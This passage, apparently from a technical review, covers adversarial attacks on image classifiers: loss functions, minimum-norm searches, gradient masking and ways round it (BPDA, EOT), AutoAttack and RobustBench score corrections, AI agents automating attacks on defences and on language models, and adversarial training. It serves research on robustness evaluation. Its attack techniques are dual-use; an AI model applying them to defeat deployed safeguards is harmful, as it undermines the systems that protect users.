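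Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradient entries were zero in a CIFAR-10 defence published by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. At ε = 0.031, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.67%. APGD reduced it to 41.16% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits and separate runs towards each wrong label.

The best-known alternative to cross-entropy is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, which compares the logits directly:

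$$L_{CW}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

It is positive exactly when a wrong label has the highest logit, so an attacker who maximises it optimises the quantity that determines whether the prediction is wrong.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses in targeted attacks that looked for the smallest ℓ2 change. On MNIST, with the target label chosen at random, a loss based on cross-entropy succeeded every time with an average change of 4.11. The targeted margin loss also succeeded every time, with an average change of 3.41. When they computed the same margin from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded only 74% of the time, with an average change of 15.06 when it did. They explain that probabilities barely change near the original image but change rapidly near an adversarial one, so no single weighting of the loss against the size of the change works well in both places.

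They also compared ways of keeping pixels in the valid range. One was the clipping used in PGD. Another expressed each pixel through a tanh function, whose output always stays in the range. The choice between these two hardly matters with a well-chosen loss such as the margin loss, for which they gave average changes of 3.41 and 3.47.

The margin loss still grows when all the logits grow. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

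$$L_{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For example, if the correct label has a logit of 8 and the next two highest logits are 6 and 4, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes the margin loss to −20 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

Across the 43 networks, APGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered the average by about five points, while the automatic step size lowered it by less than one point under cross-entropy. Results vary widely between networks, though, so a tester can't tell in advance which loss will find more errors. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, 20 steps with cross-entropy left 45.8% accuracy, while 30 steps with the margin loss left 46.8%.

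An attacker can also run a separate search towards each wrong label, which helps when the search towards the label that looked closest at the start fails. Croce and Hein found that searching towards nine labels in turn, instead of running five untargeted searches, lowered the measured accuracy of 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For the Mądry network, it fell from 46.03% to 44.28%.

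### Searching for the smallest successful change

In a minimum-norm attack, ε is a result of the search and not a setting. Carlini and Wagner turned the search for the smallest successful change into a single minimisation of

$$\|\delta\|_p+c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where f is at most 0 exactly when the attack succeeds. The constant c sets how heavily failure counts against size. If c is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged. If it is too large, the search succeeds with a needlessly large change. They chose c for each image by 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, or 200,000 steps in all. They found that 1,000 steps per round usually came close to the same answer.

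DeepFool is much cheaper. It treats the network as linear around the current image and calculates the distance to the nearest decision boundary. For the boundary between the correct label y and another label l, the ℓ∞ distance is

$$\frac{|z_l-z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

This reverses the linear argument behind FGSM by starting with the required change in score and calculating the smallest input change that produces it. In the earlier example of a linear unit, the absolute weights add up to 30.72 and the score must fall by 0.5, so the smallest sufficient change is 0.5/30.72, or about 4/255, per value. For a real network the result is approximate, so the attacker moves to the estimated boundary, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes.

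DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, which may be further from the original image than necessary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with an attack called FAB. At each step, FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections to keep the search from drifting away from the original. Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it shrinks the change to the image by 10% and continues from there, so that it follows the boundary towards closer adversarial examples. A short final search then removes any unnecessary change that remains.

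FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect its result. It still needs random restarts, for the same reason as PGD. In the two-input example, suppose the network makes a mistake wherever the loss exceeds 1. The smallest change that causes a mistake has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.58, at (0.58, −0.58) or its mirror image. The linear approximation at the centre points to (0.5, 0.5), where it predicts a loss of 1 but the actual loss is 0.25. Further estimates stay on the diagonal and never find a mistake.

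The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) keeps the gradient steps of PGD but lets the ball's radius ε vary. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes how it alternates between reducing ε, as long as the current image fools the network, and moving the image towards misclassification within the current ε. The search begins with no limit on ε so that it can first find a misclassified image at any distance. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, reports that it found consistently smaller changes than competing attacks under the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms, but only matched them under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

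One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a score for every budget, because the tester can count how many images survived each ε. PGD needs a new run for each ε. This advantage disappears at a single fixed budget, where the results depend on the network. Croce and Hein tested FAB towards nine target labels on two of Mądry and colleagues' networks. On CIFAR-10, 44.75% of images survived FAB, the same as for APGD with cross-entropy. On MNIST, 93.69% survived FAB, compared with 90.57% for APGD.

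### How effort changed the measured accuracy

Researchers have attacked Mądry and colleagues' networks more than almost any others, so the results give a good picture of how much a more thorough search lowers measured accuracy. Accuracy on their MNIST network fell from 95.6% under FGSM to 89.3% under the most thorough PGD search. Their CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate without an attack. With ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

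Mądry and colleagues also released similar networks in two public contests in 2017, *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge*. Other researchers could submit attacks at the same values of ε, which extended the record by several years:

| Attack | MNIST contest network | CIFAR-10 contest network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
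| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Best contest entry | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that became the standard test, consists of two versions of APGD, plus FAB and a method that uses no gradients. The public benchmark RobustBench still lists 44.04% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 entry. That entry is probably the contest network rather than the one described in the 2017 paper, because its accuracy without an attack is 87.14% instead of 87.3%. The fall from 45.8% to 44.04% therefore probably reflects both stronger attacks and a slight difference between the networks.

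On CIFAR-10, FGSM alone finds most of the errors. Moving to 20 steps lowers accuracy by another 8.5 points, and further steps and restarts lower it by three more. On MNIST, FGSM finds very few errors. Fifty restarts lower accuracy by almost as much as moving from FGSM to 100 steps did, so for many digits the outcome depends on where the search begins. A single 100-step run on each network would have overestimated the MNIST accuracy by at least 4.5 points and the CIFAR-10 accuracy by roughly three.

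### Does PGD stand for all gradient attacks?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They predicted that other first-order attacks would not find significantly better local maxima, which are points where no small move raises the loss. If this were true, a tester could use PGD to draw a conclusion about all first-order attacks. They compared this idea to cryptography, where a system can be secure against every attacker with limited computation even though an unlimited attacker could break it.

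Their main evidence came from restarts. For each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD at 100,000 random points in the ball and ran it until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained to resist attacks. The final losses for a given image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers.

The searches reached different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Some adversarial changes even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attacker who relied on that gradient would have missed them. The loss surface apparently has many separate peaks of similar height, which would explain why a local search does so well.

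This is good evidence that more restarts of the same search rarely find a much higher loss. It is weaker evidence about other searches, because all 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and loss function. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that PGD does not find. Small differences in loss can also change the measured accuracy, because when an image is close to being misclassified, one peak may lie just above the threshold and another just below it. This would fit the MNIST results, where restarts lowered measured accuracy by almost three points.

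For the networks they studied, the conjecture has held up fairly well under ℓ∞ budgets. After nearly four years of submissions, the best attack in the MNIST contest was only 1.6 points stronger than PGD with 50 restarts. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack improved on PGD with 10 restarts by 1.2 points. Several of the attacks that beat PGD on MNIST were still gradient attacks, with better starting points or a better choice of target label, so the conjecture is slightly too strong even here if read strictly.

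The conjecture fares much worse as a general rule. On Atzmon and colleagues' defence, two first-order attacks with the same step rule gave scores 38 points apart because one used cross-entropy and the other used a scale-free loss aimed at each wrong label in turn. Standard PGD can thus be far weaker than another gradient attack. The conjecture could still hold if "PGD" included every choice of loss and target, but a tester who ran one version would then learn little about the others.

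PGD failed in a different way on Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network when they switched to an ℓ2 budget. It found few adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, which allows changes large enough to confuse a person about the digit. An early version of their paper presented this as considerable resistance to ℓ2 attacks, but the revised version concludes that PGD greatly overestimated the network's robustness. The network had learned filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold, and these probably kept PGD from getting useful gradients. The network proved much more fragile against a decision-based attack, which uses only predicted labels, not gradients. An attacker with less information can therefore succeed where PGD fails, though this does not contradict a conjecture about gradient attacks.

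## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A gradient attack can fail even though the allowed region contains harmful changes, because the gradient does not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has misled many designers of defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the budgets in the original papers.

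### Shattered gradients

A gradient is "shattered" when it does not exist or is wrong, often because the defence contains a step that jumps instead of changing smoothly. For example, a defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image is classified. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does 101. Because a tiny change to the input almost never affects the output, the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it starts.

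The harmful changes still exist with rounding. In the earlier linear unit, which had 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, moving every input value by 8 steps in the best direction shifted the score by 0.96. With rounding, the same move takes about half the values across a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 16 steps. The average jump is still 8 steps, so the score still shifts by about 0.96.

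To attack such defences, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step g leaves the image almost unchanged, as rounding does, the simplest substitute is to skip it:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

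For the linear unit, this gradient consists of the weights, and the attacker needs only their signs. In a deep network the substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the search often takes more steps. The attacker must still use the real defence to compute the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for the output too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

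One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. But adversarial examples made for a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those examples too, so the designers' white-box attack must have missed changes that fool the model.

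BPDA reduced the accuracy to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Random defences

Some defences change the image or the network at random on every run, so the gradient changes too. Suppose the gradient for one input value is +1 in 55% of runs and −1 in the rest. Raising the value increases the loss on average, but a single run gives the wrong sign 45% of the time. The average of 400 runs has the right sign about 98% of the time.

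This averaging is the idea behind Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, the attacker maximises the average result and uses the fact that

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

In practice, the attacker draws a few transformations at each step and averages their gradients.

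One ImageNet defence enlarged each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of these combinations. They called an attack over many more "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so lucky draws cannot explain the result.

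Another defence switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a numerical problem reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at ε = 0.031.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence can also clean up an image by running a network many times in a row. The gradient of the whole process is then a product with one factor for each round. If each of 1,000 rounds shrinks the gradient by 10%, the result is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while 10% growth per round makes it too large to represent.

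PixelDefend, for example, used a model of natural images to move each input towards a more probable image nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the complete system, partly because the system's gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing gradients through this step, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

Alternatively, the attacker can search only among images that the clean-up leaves unchanged. If a function h produces such images from a list of numbers z, then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attacker can follow the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating through the loop.

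Athalye and colleagues used this approach against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the network's own outputs. Even a perfect version of the defence would not stop these, because it would leave them unchanged. The real version finds the closest output only approximately, which disrupted the attack. As a result, BPDA succeeded on just 45% of images, so this defence counts as only partly broken.

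### Masking that nobody designed

Networks can learn during training to mask their gradients, which is probably why PGD overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Masking can occur even in a fully differentiable defence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a differentiable front end that makes gradient attacks unusually ineffective. A tester therefore cannot rule out masking by checking the code for rounding, randomness and loops.

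### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence and uses full knowledge of how it works. In 2017 almost no designers tested their defences this way, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences to cover a variety of ideas, and circumvented every one. They reported results for every defence they had initially selected, so the thirteen were not picked for being easy targets. They contacted the designers of all thirteen, and those of twelve accepted that the attacks worked.

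Five of the attacks show how different the solutions were:

| Defence | Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all: keeps only the k largest activations in each layer | Estimate a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the input | 0.16% |
| Noise test: rejects images whose logits react unusually to noise | Imitate the logits of a real image from another class, and average over the noise | 0% |
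| Generative classifier: combines four loss terms and rejects unusual scores | Attack the one term that strongly affects the result, and imitate normal scores | 1% |
| New training loss: compares the output with a target vector for each class | Optimise the distance to those vectors instead of cross-entropy | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes: lets many two-class networks vote | Remove steps that make gradients brittle, and search towards each label | 5% |

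The k-winners-take-all network had kept 50.0% accuracy under attack in its designers' tests. Small changes to an input alter which activations are largest, so the output jumps and the local gradient is of little use to an attacker. But an attacker can still find which way the loss rises by averaging over many nearby points.

The noise test failed for a different reason. PGD tends to find wrong answers that are unusually stable under noise, while the Carlini-Wagner attack tends to find unusually fragile ones, and the test detects both. Searching longer would not help, because neither attack optimizes for a normal response to noise. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function "consistent" if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that the defence handles correctly.

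Tramèr and colleagues used only known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares this to fixing a broken rotation cipher by changing how far it shifts each letter. The old attack stops working, but the cipher is no more secure. He therefore recommends attacking a defence after its design is final.

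### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, so Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, a standard test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It combines two versions of APGD (one uses the cross-entropy loss, the other the DLR loss), FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image within the ℓ∞ budget and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. It needs only the network's outputs. In the rounding example, the gradient PGD uses is zero, but a random change that pushes enough values across their thresholds visibly changes the score. Square Attack can therefore expose masking that defeats the other three attacks. However, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* warns that black-box attacks like this one can be weak against randomised ensembles of networks.

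Since September 2021, the software has also checked for signs that its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to the project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. A warning means that the score may be too high and the network needs to be tested with further attacks, not that the network is weak.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack but also lists the lowest accuracy measured under any known attack. A separate column marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The benchmark excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each input. Such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

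### Corrected scores on RobustBench

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The best known attack did no better than AutoAttack on 82 of them, and on another 11 it lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points more than AutoAttack did. This is only moderate evidence that AutoAttack's scores are accurate, because some entries may never have faced a determined adaptive attack.

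Four scores fell by more than two points:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | How the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD, plus 30 restarts of Square Attack |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack, plus adversarial examples made for the underlying network |
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |

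The k-winners-take-all entry is a different network from the one whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. The neural-ODE defence adds a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. MeanSparse, which is added after training, suppresses small deviations of a network's features from their averages.

The neural-ODE and MeanSparse defences build on networks that have their own entries, which makes the corrections more revealing:

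| Defence | Underlying network | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Each addition seemed to improve robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but each network scores lower than the one it builds on under the best attack known. Further attacks might also lower the underlying networks' accuracy a little, but there is no longer any evidence that the additions improve robustness.

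RobustBench marks the AutoAttack results for k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. AutoAttack may therefore have been too weak even when RobustBench gives no warning.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) reports what looks like a large gain in robustness. The researchers trained image classifiers by letting them guess labels, partly at random, and rewarding correct guesses. They attacked one of these classifiers, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, with 250 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. It kept 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

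This resistance did not extend to other attacks. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network, again with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. Its true robust accuracy at this budget can be no higher than that, so PGD had overstated it by at least 47 points. Under Square Attack, the reward-trained network scored 11.96% and the ordinary one 11.6%.

PGD failed on the reward-trained network because each step tended to undo part of the previous one. The researchers measured a cosine similarity of about −0.2 between successive gradients on that network, compared with about 0.8 on the ordinary network. They accept that the training hides harmful inputs without removing them.

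The results under an ℓ∞ budget lead to the same conclusion. Changing all 3,072 values by 16/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of 3.48, so any change within that ℓ∞ budget also fits within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. The reward-trained network had 4.18% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, so its true accuracy at the ℓ2 budget is at most 4.18%, even though the ℓ2 attack only reduced it to 65.52%.

The ℓ2 attack was weak against ordinary networks too. By the same comparison, it left the ordinary six-layer network with 14.26% accuracy when its true accuracy was at most 0.29%. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. The researchers suggest that deeper networks learn smoother representations, but a poor search is a more likely explanation. RobustBench lists 0.0% accuracy for a different ordinary network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which limits the ℓ2 norm of any change to at most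 1.74.

The study also combined reward training with adversarial training. The resulting network had 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Some of this gain may be real, since Square Attack does not use gradients. But the network still masks gradients, since PGD left 48.63% accuracy while transferred examples left as little as 22.56%. The researchers did not design an adaptive attack for either network and acknowledge that one might reveal more weaknesses.

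### Can AI agents find the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can carry them out. An agent receives the code of a defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. The attack counts as a success if it reduces the network's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

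The benchmark contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that two researchers had rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the rewritten ones. Success on the easy code was a poor guide to success on the original code:

| Model | Rewritten defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
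| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. When following the gradient did not lead to adversarial examples, the agents never found the cause. One agent invented a gradient for a step that had none, using the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for an attack.

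Some failures had little to do with robustness. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because they kept calling functions missing from that version. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer could afford many attempts.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their results probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could study more than 30 published attacks on language models devised new white-box attacks that outperformed all of them. Without access to the earlier attacks, the agents did much worse. This weakens the claim that nobody can automate the work, although inventing a better general attack is a different task from finding the flaw in an unfamiliar defence.

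### Practical checks

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. Each one contradicts something that must hold if the attack is working properly:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | Extra steps should help, so the longer search has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can use every black-box method as well |
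| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | A useful gradient should beat guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
| A much larger ε hardly increases the success rate | The larger region includes every change in the smaller one |
| An attack with no limit on ε fails on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |

Several of the defences above showed these signs. Thermometer encoding and the reward-trained network had lower accuracy against transferred examples than against white-box attacks. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the reward-trained network's accuracy by only about two points. The error-correcting codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every image a uniform gray.

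A tester can add some checks that take little work. Running the attack on an undefended network shows whether it works at all. If the defence builds on an existing network, the tester should make adversarial examples for that network and try them on the defended one, as in the neural-ODE case. The tester should use BPDA if any step of the defence blocks gradients, and EOT if any step is random. The tester should also combine the results of several attacks image by image, because two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy might succeed on different images and together leave 0%.

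Even if all of these attacks fail, the defence may have a weakness that none of them targets. This problem also occurs outside image classification. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that of five defences for text-based agents that withstood a fixed set of attacks, only one withstood attacks that adapted to it.

A failed attack is most informative when skilled people with a strong incentive to succeed have tried to break the final version of a defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has been tested this way. Its designers ran all five checks in the table, Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking, and later attacks lowered its accuracy by only a few points. Its listed score of 44.04% is therefore probably close to its true robust accuracy, though only a certificate could prove it.

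## How much does training against attacks help?

Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network hard to attack by training it on attacked images. Nearly all the top-ranked networks on RobustBench were trained this way. At ε = 8/255, the best of them have reached about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. This training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually leads to more mistakes on ordinary images.

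### A minimum over maxima

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the attacker solves an inner problem, maximizing the loss within a perturbation budget ε, and the trainer solves an outer problem, minimizing that maximum loss. Because ε is part of the training objective, the network learns to resist changes within that particular budget.

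Nobody can solve either problem exactly. In practice, the trainer alternates between them for each small batch of images:

1. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image in the batch with PGD.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues did not restart the attack within a batch, because each image got a new random start the next time it came up in training.

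### Why train on the attack's output?

The second step treats the attacked image as fixed, although the attacker chose it for the current weights. Once the weights change, a different δ may be the most harmful, so it is not obvious that lowering the loss at the old δ lowers the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which it does. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss is smooth in θ and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

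$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

A tiny change to the weights may shift the most harmful δ slightly, but it won't make a clearly less harmful δ the most harmful one. Near a maximum, a small shift in δ barely changes the loss. To a first approximation, the worst-case loss therefore changes as if δ were fixed. For example, if the loss is θδ − δ²/2, the most harmful δ is θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which is also θ.

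Training real networks breaks the theorem's conditions. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, which matters little because training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the step still makes progress against the changes in that region. This is weaker than progress against the whole budget, and a bad enough attack can stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the example of an attacker maximising max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at x′ = 1, but an attack that gets stuck at x′ ≤ 0, where the function is flat, gives the trainer a gradient of zero.

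The remaining problem is ties. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that if several changes are equally harmful, the trainer can use the gradient at any of them. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) disproves this with a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. A simple case with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how. Let two changes A and B produce the losses

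$$L_A=1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad L_B=1-2\theta_1+\theta_2$$

Both losses are 1 at the start. A trainer who sees only A moves against the gradient of A's loss with a step size of 0.1, to θ₁ = −0.2 and θ₂ = −0.1. The loss at A falls to 0.5, but the loss at B rises to 1.3. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both to 0.9. The paper's remedy is to compute several adversarial examples per image and look for a direction that lowers the loss on all of them.

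Near-ties may well be common, since PGD finds many separate peaks of similar height on a single image. But the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained their networks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply and that the method works anyway. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The proof assumes that each side responds with its best possible move, whereas real training takes small steps, so the result doesn't predict failure in practice.

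### The training attack matters

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255:

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM examples gives the network no useful protection against PGD, even though its accuracy against FGSM is nearly perfect. Its accuracy is also higher on FGSM examples than on ordinary photographs, which is a reason to be suspicious of the FGSM result. Researchers call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change and produces a very restricted set of patterns, so the network can learn to recognise those patterns instead of resisting them.

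The network also has to be large enough for training against attacks to help. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a version with narrower layers scored 79.4% without an attack and 43.7% under 20 steps of PGD, both lower than the wide network's scores.

### The collapse of one-step training

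PGD training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. This makes one-step training attractive despite the table above, and it can work for a while. Then, in a failure called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing, often within a single pass through the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

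Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Two consecutive copies looked like this:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

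The training attack no longer produced effective perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. A weak test would have missed the problem, because accuracy measured under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the network collapsed. This is the gradient masking described in the previous section, occurring in the middle of training.

Pan also explains why training does not repair the damage. The training loss is nearly the same for the robust and collapsed weights, so minimizing it does little to restore robustness. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average that was still robust to the collapsed weights, the loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy.

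Most remedies change the attack or the loss. A random start before the FGSM step often prevents the collapse, as *SORA* (2026) recounts in its survey of earlier work, and later methods use larger random noise or adjust the step size during training. Others penalise the network when its gradients at neighbouring points disagree, or when its outputs for clean and attacked images differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty such methods on the same CIFAR-10 network, without extra data:

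| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM, larger noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM, gradient penalty (GradAlign) | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| FGSM, output penalty (NuAT) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

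Plain FGSM training scores 37.3% here rather than zero because the benchmark keeps the copy of the network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which comes from before the collapse. Random starts aren't a dependable remedy, since their score varied by about five points between runs. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. That is true of plain PGD training, but PGD training with averaged weights scores slightly higher than every other method in the table, using more than twice as much compute as NuAT.

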